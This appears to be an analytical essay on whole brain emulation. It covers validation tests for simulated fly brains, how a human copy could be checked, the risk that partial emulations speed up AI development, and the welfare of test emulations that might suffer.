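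Muñoz Arias also ran the female map and the newer male map with no odour rule, to see what the wiring could do alone. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each map. When something pushed a leg joint, the fly's motor neurons resisted the push. This reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors, so it did not depend on favourable body settings. But the wiring alone did not produce coordinated behaviour. The fly never held itself upright, tipped over when it tried to walk on six legs, and rolled past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second in free flight. To make it walk or fly properly, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers like the ones in Eon's demonstration.

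The study compared the real network with several kinds of scramble. One shuffled connections across the whole nervous system, another swapped partners only among neurons of the same type, and a third kept every connection but shuffled the number of synapses in each. The response to sugar survived the swaps within a type but failed when the synapse counts were shuffled. A model that feeds correctly may therefore capture what flies have in common but nothing specific to one fly. Muñoz Arias usually made only five networks of each kind, so the real network would fall outside their range by chance a third of the time. Findings that hold across several kinds of scramble and both maps are more reliable.

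The two studies do much of what the critics had asked for. They use untrained links between brain and body, compare real wiring with scrambled wiring, and show that some reflexes and feeding responses depend on the wiring. They do not show that either model is a faithful emulation. The simulated flies of Minnick and colleagues behaved well even though their neural activity differed greatly from a living fly's. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which help it learn about smells. In the model, an odour activated 68 per cent of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone.

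This fault also affected learning. The researchers simulated punishment by weakening certain synapses while a fly was smelling an odour, and the fly then avoided that odour. But flies punished with no odour present learned to avoid it just as well. The model learned properly only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value. The untrained flies found 95 per cent of the sources, which gave no reason to suspect these problems.

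### What a proper test would include

A minimal brain emulation is a model that does just enough to count as an emulation of a brain, however inaccurate it may be. The definition of emulation suggests four criteria:

- It covers the whole brain.
- Its wiring comes from measurements of a real brain and is not filled in at random.
- The modelled neurons produce the behaviour, with no outside controller doing their work.
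- It includes the update rules, so that experience can change it.

Eon's fly fails the third and fourth criteria. CerebroSim, the human-sized model on the Shenzhen supercomputer, fails the second and fourth. The October fly comes closer to meeting all four, but it relies on a hand-written rule to steer and can learn at only one class of synapse. All three are at most partial emulations. A model that met all four criteria would still need further tests to show how faithful it was.

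The most direct test is whether the emulation can predict recordings of neural activity that its builders have never seen. Its score should be compared with the best a perfect model could achieve, because even a real neuron does not respond identically every time. If a neuron's responses to repeated trials have a correlation of 0.64, a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with any one trial. Testers would also need to record the animal while it was doing nothing in particular. Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, the neurons that track which way the fly is facing.

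Testers should also disturb the emulation and the living brain in the same way and compare the results. A model can match normal activity for the wrong reasons, but such a model is less likely to respond correctly when someone silences one of its neurons. Shiu and colleagues silenced six kinds of neuron that the model predicted a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards water, and five that it predicted the fly does not need. The predictions were right for five of the first group and four of the second. The October fly did less well. Activating one pair of steering neurons slows a living fly but sped up the virtual one. Activating another type makes a living fly walk forward but slowed the virtual one.

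Some of the model's failures revealed what the wiring map had left out. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump partly through electrical junctions, which the map does not record. In the model, the signal did not reach the jump muscle's neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand. Tests that never required the simulated fly to escape would have missed this fault.

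Scrambled wiring is a useful control only if the scrambled brain keeps the same links to the body and the scramble matches the claim being tested. To show that an emulation copies one particular fly, researchers should compare it with an emulation of another healthy fly. Even then, the two maps can differ because of gaps in the data. Muñoz Arias found that a rotating pattern could steer the male fly in both directions but the female only to the right, probably because much of the female's left visual system was still unlabelled.

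Memory provides the clearest test of whether a copy resembles one individual. Researchers could train ten flies to avoid one of two odours, chosen for each fly by coin toss. A second team, which did not know which odour each fly had been trained to avoid, would scan the flies, run the emulations and see which odour each copy avoided. Guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The 2026 studies did not attempt this. Minnick and colleagues taught their virtual fly to avoid an odour after they had built it, which shows that the model can change but not that a scan can recover a memory formed in a living brain.

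Researchers should fix the standard for success before they see the results. Minnick and colleagues did so for their tests of individual pathways, and only seven of the fifteen met every criterion. Another fly study, *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), promises to publish dated plans and a table that traces every number to its source file. A programme that kept its work secret would find it harder to prove that it had not changed its standard after seeing the results.

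### Why a human is harder to test

Researchers could not collect the same evidence from a human volunteer. To see individual neurons light up, they would have to put fluorescent proteins in the cells and open the skull, and even then they could see only about a millimetre deep. Electrodes reach deeper but sample very few cells. Electrodes that recorded 8,600 neurons would cover one in ten million of the brain's neurons, and researchers would still have to find each of those neurons in the scan.

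Brain scanners that are safe for people cover the whole brain but give only one value for each small cube of tissue, which usually holds thousands of neurons or more. Even if a cube held only 120 neurons and 12 of them were active, the 12 could be chosen in about ten million billion ways, and a scanner that registered only the total would give the same reading for all of them. An emulation could therefore match every reading while the wrong neurons fired throughout the emulated brain.

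After the scan, the team could no longer take measurements from the volunteer. If the copy later seemed unusually anxious in crowds, the team could not observe the volunteer in a crowd for comparison. Before the scan, it would therefore have to predict which faults might appear and record the relevant behaviour. The team could also ask the volunteer's friends and family about the copy, but people adjust their memories of someone and may badly want the copy to be real.

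Memory would again be one of the better tests. Before the scan, the volunteer could write down events that nobody else knew about and mix in invented ones. An interviewer who did not know which were which would then ask the copy about them. A copy that remembered the real events and rejected the invented ones would have recovered something specific to the volunteer. The programme would have to keep language models out of the link between the brain model and the copy's voice, because a language model could turn a few crude signals into fluent conversation, just as Eon's controllers turned such signals into a walk. Even a copy that passed the memory test might have the wrong emotions, or a personality that changed slowly over the following months.

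### What flies, mice and monkeys can settle

Because a human emulation would be so hard to check directly, much of the evidence that it is faithful would have to come from using the same method on animals. A cautious programme would start with flies, then move to mice and then to monkeys or other primates, correcting the method at each stage.

Flies are the best animals for finding basic errors, because researchers can breed thousands of them, silence chosen neurons and compare several brain maps of the same species. They could also run the coin-toss memory test on many flies. If that test failed, a human scan would have little chance of preserving a lifetime of memories. Even a method that passed might fail on a mammal, because a mammal's brain has a different structure and different cell types.

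A mouse has a cortex and a hippocampus, which mammals need to form many kinds of memory. Researchers can record from about a million of its neurons, teach it a route through a maze, and test whether an emulation of its brain knows the route. A mouse emulation would therefore test both the scan and the update rules on a brain broadly similar in structure to a human one. It is also a long way off. Eon said in March 2026 that it wanted to emulate a mouse within two years, but the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the wiring map alone to take another 10 to 15 years.

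Monkey brains are closer than mouse brains to human brains in size and organisation. Monkeys can also learn complicated tasks over many months, so a team could check whether a copy had kept skills and preferences that a mouse never has. But the programme would have to kill the monkeys to scan them, and could probably use only a few, so even a run of successes would be weak evidence that the method was reliable. If the method ruined one emulation in four, all three emulations from three monkeys would still be sound 42 per cent of the time. With ten mice, all ten would be sound only about 6 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to emulate many mice before scanning any monkey.

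Success with animals would not guarantee success with a person. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so an error rate that left ten tracing mistakes in a mouse would leave about 24,000 in a human. Animal tests also could not show whether the method preserved language, religious belief or a memory from forty years earlier, or whether an emulation was conscious.

The first human emulation would be a test no matter how well the animal work had gone. But researchers who had completed the series of animal emulations would at least know which faults to look for and how long they had taken to appear.

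## Running partial emulations before a whole one exists

Long before a programme could test a whole human emulation, it would have working models of parts of a brain, or of whole brains with important processes left out. A programme short of time or money would have good reasons to run these partial emulations. They might also be more useful to AI developers than to anyone trying to copy a person.

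### Kinds of partial emulation

A model of a single region, such as the visual cortex, could turn images into the patterns of firing that the living region would produce. It needs signals from the rest of the brain, which engineers must supply from recordings or a cruder model. An hour of recorded input lets it run for an hour. A hurried programme would use regional models mainly for testing, because an error is easier to find in one region than in a whole brain. If memory sets the cost, a region with one per cent of the brain's synapses would need 100 to 400 H100-class chips, which many companies could afford. Drug developers are likely customers. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that a group planning detailed emulations counted the use of a mouse model in drug development as one mark of success.

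A frozen emulation covers the whole brain but leaves out the rules for updating synapses, so they never change. It could still answer questions about the original person's past, but it would probably stop behaving plausibly within minutes. That is long enough to demonstrate it to a minister or to interrogate it. A military programme could start a frozen copy of a captured officer, ask one question, then reset the copy and ask the next, without the copy ever knowing how many questions had come before. At 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour, each 30-second run would cost about 170 to 670 dollars.

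A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers dividing a large problem among many short-lived copies, each of which runs for a fixed time and passes on its results. The post's author doubts that copies lasting two or even thirty minutes could do research important enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. Five to ten hours might be enough, though much of the computing would be wasted, and a month probably would be. A copy that worked for hours would need at least some of the update rules, so a fully frozen one is mostly useful for short answers.

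A generic brain combines data from many donors and leaves out what made each of them an individual. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic. With good update rules it could run indefinitely and learn, but it would have nobody's memories, and its builders would have to educate it. A team in a hurry might prefer a generic brain because data from one donor can fill gaps in another's. It would also be easier to sell, since no donor could claim to be the original.

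A low-detail model doesn't need a complete wiring map. Its builders record brain activity and behaviour, then train a machine-learning system to reproduce both. Strictly, this is closer to a simulation than an emulation. Rao describes a plan by the neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut to record freely moving rodents and use language-model methods to predict what their brains and bodies do next. At the same workshop, Mineault estimated that researchers might already have nearly enough data to train such systems, since a million hours of neural recordings corresponds to about a trillion of the text fragments that language models learn from.

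Low-detail models appeal to a programme in a hurry because they are cheap and the people recorded need not die. The workshop's rough estimates were at least 20 million dollars and four years for a mouse, 100 million and five to six years for a macaque, and 1 to 2 billion and seven years for a human. These timelines are uncertain, as the workshop's own working group on low-detail models allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human one. Such a model could run for as long as its circumstances resembled those in the recordings, but its builders would have little reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones.

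A project that pools brain recordings from many people is already under way. In July, Rothschild Foundation Hospital (2026) announced plans to record brain activity in natural conditions and during reasoning tasks, and to train a "human brain foundation model" on the results. Its stated aims are scientific and medical, and it does not propose to copy anyone's brain.

### The argument that unfinished emulations would feed AI

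*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation could be very valuable, because it would have human values and might help to protect people from dangerous AI. But it argues that researchers can reach a whole emulation only through partial ones, which contain some of the methods that make brains intelligent. AI developers would use those methods before anyone finished the emulation, so most progress would increase the danger from AI without bringing the benefit. The post says that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad".

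If the premises hold, the partial emulations do harm even if the project never produces a whole one, which is the only source of benefit. A project with a 5 per cent chance of success would then be worthwhile only if the whole emulation did more than twenty times as much good as the partial ones did harm.

The claim that researchers must build partial emulations first is hard to dispute. Some parts of a brain are much easier to scan and model than others, so emulations of those parts will work years earlier. Even a team that tried to copy a whole brain at once would need small models to test its methods, and a method that could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex. A sealed project might keep its partial emulations from outsiders, though according to the post, a project so large and long probably couldn't stay sealed. In a national crash programme, the state could pass the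 results to its own AI developers without any leak.

### Whether partial emulations contain anything AI developers need

A partial emulation's usefulness to AI developers depends on what it includes. The post says that a copy lasting one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, so a frozen emulation would add little. The update rules are more worrying, because they let a brain keep learning. The post argues that if a finished emulation could do things that AI cannot, some earlier stage of the project must already have put part of that ability into a computer. One commenter replied that a cautious programme would start with flies and mice, whose emulations could not become dangerous however long they ran. The author answered that somebody else could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex and train it.

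Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with the post about projects to emulate a complete human brain. But Byrnes argues in the comments that mapping the brain's wiring would do more good than harm. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of smaller studies already examine, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about it. A map is also a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new.

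Byrnes also considers copying without understanding impractical, and says that the fastest modern computer could not simulate Pong, a 1972 video game, in real time if it had to model every transistor. This comparison overstates the difficulty if 10,000 to 40,000 chips can run a human brain at normal speed. But the number of chips needed still supports Byrnes's conclusion, since a developer would gain little from a piece of cortex that needed hundreds of chips to do what ordinary AI does with a few. To benefit much, the developer would have to extract the learning method and run it on fewer chips.

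The wiring map could help with AI safety because it would cover what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, a few thousand small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as avoiding loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. The map would show which to study first, and might reveal how compassion works in people and how to build something like it into AI. Developers do not need that knowledge to make AI more powerful, so publishing it should do little to speed them up.

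The post's author is less certain about wiring maps than about complete emulation projects, but doubts that research that avoids the core of intelligence can explain what values are. Publishing a map would also help others build partial emulations. Even if Byrnes is right, the argument covers only wiring maps, and a crash programme would also have to find the update rules.

The same distinction weakens an older reply to the worry that emulation research might reveal how to build superintelligent AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a Carboncopies Foundation workshop where Koene raised this worry. Koene and Sandberg concluded that the research need not reveal this, because emulation depends more on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons than on understanding the brain's algorithms. Experience with language models gives their conclusion some support, since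 engineers can read every internal value in such a model and still not understand how it reaches its answers.

But developers could use a copied circuit without understanding it. They could train it as one component of a larger AI, just as they already train networks whose workings they cannot explain. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised a related possibility at the workshop: giving up some of an emulation's humanity might bring an advantage. If so, a programme in a race might deliberately stop at a partial emulation that worked well.

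### Flourish and other buyers

Some AI developers are already looking for the brain's algorithms. The post's main example is Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a Wired report that investors valued the company at 2.5 billion dollars and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the funding. Flourish plans a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons thought to be important for processing information. The post quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

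Flourish mainly advertises lower energy use. It says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) describes the promised AI as using about as much power as a laptop. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. A frozen emulation cannot learn continuously, so Flourish is seeking roughly the knowledge that the post considers most dangerous.

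Flourish is good evidence that AI developers would want such knowledge. It is weaker evidence that emulation research would supply it, because the company plans to collect its own data and is not trying to copy a person. Deutscher describes the company's plans, not an algorithm it has found. The size of the investment is also an imperfect measure of the idea's quality, because Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

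The Astera Institute, a research funder, connects brain research and AI more directly. It committed more than 600 million dollars over a decade to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao (Astera, 2025). According to Astera's *Program Update*, the programme runs "in tight integration" with a division that builds AI meant to learn as people do, so a discovery could reach AI developers without leaving the organisation.

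States have shown interest too. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* credits IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, with driving the development of tools for mapping neural circuits. IARPA did this through its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme.

People outside these organisations can pick up published data just as fast. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the game-playing and Bitcoin-trading "fly brains" appeared within about six weeks of the full publication of the male fly's map. These projects show that the data can be reused quickly, but they don't show that the results are useful.

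### An estimate of one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the harm from speeding up AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that 100 million dollars spent on emulation would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21 per cent of a year, so the investment would bring advanced AI forward by a little less than a day. Both assumptions are hard to check, and if each figure were 10 per cent, advanced AI would arrive about four days sooner. djbinder discloses that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, including this estimate, and that they are less polished than the main text.

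The 3 per cent figure is based on the history of AI and on present spending. According to the post, AI may have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to have many worth taking. On that view, the past is a poor guide to how much a nearly successful emulation project would contribute. The estimate also treats emulation as average neuroscience, although emulation researchers would deliberately look for the update rules. If neuroscience contributed 10 per cent of AI progress and the emulation project supplied half of that, the gain would be 5 per cent of a year, or 18 days.

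A crash programme would also spend much more than 100 million dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, 10 billion dollars would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks on the original assumptions. It probably would not, since the extra money might mostly buy microscopes, or might pay for a crucial discovery. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a national race, though it is a good reason not to worry much about a small grant.

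### What current AI changes

The AI systems of late 2026 write software and do research at an expert level, and their developers built them without emulating a brain. Byrnes contrasts language models, which apply existing knowledge well, with brains, which can work out something new. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which weakens that contrast. Emulation research could still reveal valuable ways to learn continuously, from few examples or with little energy, but developers may find them by other means first.

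The post responds to the view that the leak no longer matters by arguing that if AI has nothing left to gain from the brain, a finished emulation would have no special abilities with which to protect anyone. If it did have such abilities, AI developers could take them. This argument counts against plans that rely on an emulation being cleverer than AI, but not against copying a particular person because one trusts their values or judgement. Such a copy could be valuable even if AI developers learned nothing from it.

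The strength of the argument therefore depends on why the race is happening. If advanced AI has made emulation feasible by doing most of the research, developers already have systems that can search for better algorithms, and partial emulations would add little. A race is also likely under an international restriction on AI, and there partial emulations could add a great deal. Even while inspectors counted chips and watched AI companies, researchers in a permitted emulation programme could work out how brains learn and publish their findings as neuroscience. Any agreement that left emulation legal would need to cover the update rules and partial emulations, or developers could use them to build the AI it was meant to restrict.

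djbinder gives only a 1 per cent chance to a world in which emulations are useful for safety and countries also agree to a moratorium on AI. That makes the scenario unlikely, but it does not make the leak harmless if the scenario occurs.

### Systems without an advocate

Freezing an emulation by leaving out its update rules would keep the most useful algorithms away from AI developers, but it would also leave a mind unable to remember what anyone had done to it. Bradley and Saad argue that AI development should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Freezing an emulation reduces the risk of creating a dangerous system but may increase the risk of mistreatment.

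An emulation of a whole brain could complain about its treatment and ask for a lawyer. An emulation that is reset to a saved state could also object, but it would not remember objecting after the reset. A model of a single brain region could not say anything. It is uncertain whether any of these systems could suffer, which is a reason to decide in advance who may represent their interests.

Rules written for whole persons could easily miss partial emulations. Extending research protections to every copy run from a brain scan would cover a frozen emulation, but a model of one region is not clearly a copy of anyone. A generic brain may have thousands of donors, none of whom has an obvious right to speak for it. A low-detail model might use recordings from living people, who would be natural advocates for it if they could find out that it used their data. Rothschild Foundation Hospital plans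 to anonymise its data, which would protect donors' privacy but make it difficult for them to find out.

If protections covered only whole emulations, a programme could also evade them by deleting a small region or switching off the update rules during an experiment and calling the result a fragment. Yet someone who cannot form new memories, or who has lost part of their brain to surgery, is still a person and keeps every legal right.

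Some researchers hope to produce consciousness, which would give a partial emulation a claim to protection. Astera Neuro seeks to "understand and engineer consciousness", according to *Thank You to Our Sponsors* (2026), a page from the neuroscience conference CCN. Rao lists abuse among the risks of low-detail models, along with greater uncertainty about how to test them for consciousness.

A better rule would depend on what a system contains and can do, whatever its builders call it. The rule could require the programme to appoint an outsider to represent the interests of any large model built from human brain data before the model's first run. The representative would need a complete log of runs, since a frozen copy could not report on earlier ones, and the power to make a refusal in one run apply to all later runs. For a frozen copy, the representative should also be able to stop the programme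 from deleting the original scan, because researchers who later worked out the missing update rules might need only that scan to run the person as a whole.

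## Suffering in test emulations

Anyone appointed to represent a test emulation would have to decide which experiments to object to, and the decision would depend on what the emulation can feel. Engineers run test emulations to find faults, so many of the emulations will be faulty, and some of the faults could cause pain. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, so a programme would have to decide how to treat its emulations despite that uncertainty.

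### The principle of analogy

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly unless they have a good reason not to. In a talk summarised in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg applied this to laboratories, arguing that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may be too painful for an emulated one.

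The argument for the principle has four premises:

1. A living mouse can suffer, and it is wrong to make it suffer without a good enough reason.
2. An accurate emulation reproduces the causal processes in the mouse's brain, including the ones that produce its pain.
3. Those processes may be all that pain requires, whatever carries them out.
4. If something may well be able to suffer, and protecting it costs little by comparison, people ought to protect it.

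Few people would dispute that mice can suffer. A good emulation reproduces the brain's causal processes by definition, though early ones do so less fully. Most of the disagreement is over whether those processes are enough for suffering, and *What Is a Mind?* defends the view that they are with a thought experiment. A surgeon replaces one piece of a person's brain with a device that does exactly the same job. The person speaks and behaves as before, so it would be absurd to say their experience had changed. The surgeon then replaces another piece, and another, until no biological brain is left. If experience stayed the same at each step, it must depend on what the pieces do and not on what they are made of.

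The thought experiment cannot rule out that the person's experience might fade while the devices kept them talking normally, because the person would report the same feelings either way. But the principle depends only on the weaker claim that an emulation may be able to feel pain.

The principle is also less strict than it seems. Laboratories give living mice cancer and epilepsy, and kill most of them afterwards, so a programme that treated emulated mice like real ones could still harm them severely. The principle would mainly require researchers to justify each harm. If a faulty emulation had spent a week in something like a continuous seizure, reviewers would ask whether they would have approved a week of seizures in a living mouse, and for what purpose.

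Researchers have good reason to set the principle aside for some systems. CerebroSim, the human-sized model in Shenzhen, is not a copy of anyone's brain, so it has no original whose feelings it might share.

### Whether simulated pain hurts

In *Can computers think*, the philosopher John Searle attacked the view that running the right program is enough to make a mind on any hardware, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and by the same reasoning simulated pain doesn't hurt anyone. But a simulated calculator really does add, because addition consists of getting from the right inputs to the right answer. Searle's objection holds only if pain is like the storm rather than like addition, and no experiment has shown whether it is.

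*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports a narrower doubt raised by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Consciousness might depend on the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, or on the particular hardware of the brain. If so, an emulation would have to copy much finer detail than its builders expect before it could feel anything.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a more definite answer for ordinary computers. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, beyond what they would do separately. The cortex scores highly because its neurons form dense loops. An ordinary chip scores very low whatever program it runs, because each transistor directly affects only a few others. An emulated mouse on such a chip could therefore behave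 as if it were in agony and feel nothing, while the same emulation might suffer on a chip whose physical circuits were connected like a brain's.

Researchers disagree sharply about this theory, so a programme that relied on it to justify ignoring distress would be taking a large risk with the emulation's welfare. If the programme used the theory to assure an ethics committee that its test emulations were not conscious, it would also have to tell its human volunteers that their own copies would not be conscious.

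Another objection is that early emulations will be too badly broken to feel anything. Sandberg partly accepts this, saying in an interview carried by MacSurfer that an emulation in the equivalent of an epileptic seizure is probably not conscious but is getting close to something worrying. Many emulations that only produce noise may well feel nothing, but as engineers keep correcting the faults, the emulation has to pass through a stage in which it is nearly right. A brain does not have to work properly to suffer, since people in some kinds of seizure remain aware and people with delirium can be terrified.

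None of these objections makes the chance of suffering negligible. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, describe a familiar animal welfare principle that uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient should not be a reason to leave it unprotected. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that emulated mice can suffer. Putting 1,000 of them through an hour of apparent agony then carries the same expected harm as an hour of agony for 100 living mice. If painkillers would prevent it but delay the experiment by a day, the committee should insist on them.

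Caution can also do harm. Żuradzki, writing about laboratory-grown substitutes for human brains, argues that regulators should weigh the consequences of giving them too much moral status as well as too little. If protecting a model that feels nothing delayed a dementia treatment by five years, patients would suffer in the meantime. This is a good argument against banning experiments because of a very small chance of suffering, but it hardly applies to safeguards that delay research by a few days.

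Multiplying small chances by large numbers can also lead to absurd results, since someone could give a spreadsheet a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling pain and then worry about billions of spreadsheets. The principle of analogy avoids most of this problem because it applies only to copies of brains that can already suffer.

### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

Metzinger (2013) proposed a stricter norm, that nobody should create artificial suffering, or risk creating it, without good reasons. He asks readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives an application to breed cognitively disabled human infants for urgent scientific reasons. The committee would presumably refuse. He thinks the first conscious machines would resemble these infants, with many deficits caused by their builders' mistakes. They would feel those deficits and, as Gizmodo relates, would have no political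 lobby and no representative on any ethics committee.

The comparison fits a human test emulation well. Its builders would expect it to have serious cognitive faults and would use them to learn what to fix. But the infants would certainly be conscious, while an emulation might not be. The infants' impairments would also be the aim of the research, whereas engineers would want a healthy emulation and settle for an impaired one. That difference matters less if the engineers know that the first hundred attempts will probably be impaired. The comparison fits animal emulations less well, because committees already let laboratories breed mice with brain disorders.

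*Artificial suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Because people can copy software and run it fast, a single mistake could lead to what Metzinger calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, meaning a vast increase in bad experiences. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) adds that people have no reliable way to detect or relieve such suffering, so it could grow out of control.

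*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that feel bad, and experience its self-model as itself, so that it cannot stand back from the bad feeling. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these, the system would not suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) builds on Metzinger's analysis. It defines suffering as a bad feeling that the sufferer cannot simply wish away, and explores ways to avoid it through the self-model. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that a system could keep the useful functions of pain, such as steering behaviour away from damage, without the suffering.

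Designers of an emulation have much less freedom than designers of a new kind of AI, because they are supposed to copy the brain's existing self-model and bad feelings. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, Metzinger (2015) asked whether every advanced mind must suffer or whether suffering is an accident of human evolution. In either case, an emulation of a human brain would inherit the capacity to suffer.

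Taken literally, the moratorium would prohibit an attempt to emulate a mouse, since the researchers would know they might make the emulation conscious. It would do less to stop a human emulation, which even Schons's optimistic estimate puts in the late 2040s. If human emulation took a decade or two longer, the ban would end before it was needed, and researchers would have lost years in which they might have learned to recognise distress in animal emulations. Metzinger partly answers this objection by proposing to refine the ban as evidence comes in.

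A race would make both rules harder to uphold. The 2013 norm allows researchers to risk suffering for good reasons, and a government that feared its rival would claim to have a good reason. The moratorium proposed in 2021 is strict, but a state that obeyed it could not be sure that others would. Chomanski warns that a ban might also leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. These problems make a universal ban hard to enforce, but they do not weaken Metzinger's argument that the research is dangerous.

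### How development could cause suffering

A small error in the model's settings could produce something like a seizure. Some neurons excite others and some inhibit them, and if inhibition is slightly too weak, activity can spread through the brain and keep going. In the model fly that Minnick and colleagues built, cells involved in learning kept firing after an odour had gone. A similar fault in an emulated mouse's pain pathways could make the pain of a pinprick continue without stopping.

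Faults in the emulation of the brain's chemical messengers could be harder to recognise. Drugs that block acetylcholine, one of these messengers, can make a healthy person delirious. An emulation in which acetylcholine had too little effect might be similarly confused and frightened, even though its individual neurons fired at normal rates. Errors in the update rules might produce a low mood or constant fear after several weeks.

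The simulated body could also cause suffering. People feel that they are suffocating when carbon dioxide builds up in their blood, so an emulated brain would need a plausible carbon dioxide level. If an engineer set the level too high, or the body model left out the signals that the lungs send when they fill, the emulation might feel short of breath for as long as it ran. People who lose a limb often feel pain where it used to be, and an emulation without a body might feel something similar across the whole of it. It would also need things to see, hear and do. If the links from the brain to the muscles failed, the emulation could not show that anything was wrong.

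Restarting from a saved state would repeat these experiences. Suppose that a copy wakes in a panic and the engineers save it a second later because its visual system is working. If they start the next 1,000 tests of vision from that state, the tests will produce 1,000 panics, and each copy will experience its panic as the first. Engineers might also run thousands of versions with slightly different settings to find one that works, and learn from the ones that go wrong.

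A programme might want to keep a suffering emulation running for a long time because stopping it would mean losing data. It might be waiting to see faults in learning and mood that develop slowly. It might also want a complete record of what every neuron does, which no living brain can provide, to train models of the brain that need less computing power. Drug developers might want an emulated mouse in chronic pain to test painkillers on.

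### How much suffering the hardware could hold

The supply of computers limits how much test emulations could experience. One per cent of the 40 million H100 equivalents expected worldwide by the end of 2026 is 400,000 chips, enough to run 20 human emulations at 20,000 chips each. At five times natural speed, they would together live through 100 years of experience in a year, equal to nearly 900,000 one-hour tests.

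No comparable hardware estimate exists for a mouse, but its neuron count gives a rough one. A mouse brain has about 1,200 times fewer neurons than a human brain. If the number of chips falls in proportion, emulating a mouse brain would take about 16 chips.

| | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 70 million |
| Chips for each emulation | 20,000 | about 16 |
| Emulations running at once on 400,000 chips | 20 | about 24,600 |
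| Years of experience in one year at five times natural speed | 100 | about 123,000 |
| Computing cost per hour for each emulation | 40,000 dollars | about 33 dollars |

The mouse figures assume that each mouse neuron needs as much memory and computing as a human one, that mouse and human emulations have the same top speed, and that the chips run continuously all year. If these requirements scaled with brain volume instead, a mouse would need only about eight chips and the number of mice would roughly double. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips for a human adds a further uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Nobody has a working emulation, so the figures describe only what the hardware could run if one existed.

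Large totals matter only if many of the runs are distressing. If 5 per cent of the mouse runs involved severe distress, and there were a 10 per cent chance that emulated mice could feel it, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 600 years of severe distress in living mice. Laboratories already use many millions of living mice a year, so this would add to an existing problem rather than create one on a wholly new scale.

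The cost per mouse may be more worrying than the total cost. Running 400,000 chips costs about 7 billion dollars a year, which only a state or a very large company could pay. Running a single emulated mouse would cost about as much per hour as a junior technician. Once a working mouse emulation leaked or was published, thousands of laboratories and companies could run it, as could individuals with no ethics committee.

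### Safeguards and the time they take

Animal researchers use three principles to limit harm. Replacement means answering a question without using an animal that might suffer. Reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means hurting them less. All three can apply to emulations, and some of the measures would save time.

Emulations can themselves replace some laboratory animals. Sandberg's talk described an emulated mouse as the ideal laboratory animal, which could take the place of many living ones. That is a benefit only if the emulation suffers less than the animals it replaces. Engineers could also look for seizure-prone settings in a model of a small patch of cortex before running a whole brain. The smaller model is faster and cheaper, so this would probably shorten the work. But some faults appear only when brain regions are connected, and there is no replacement for testing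 the connected regions to find them.

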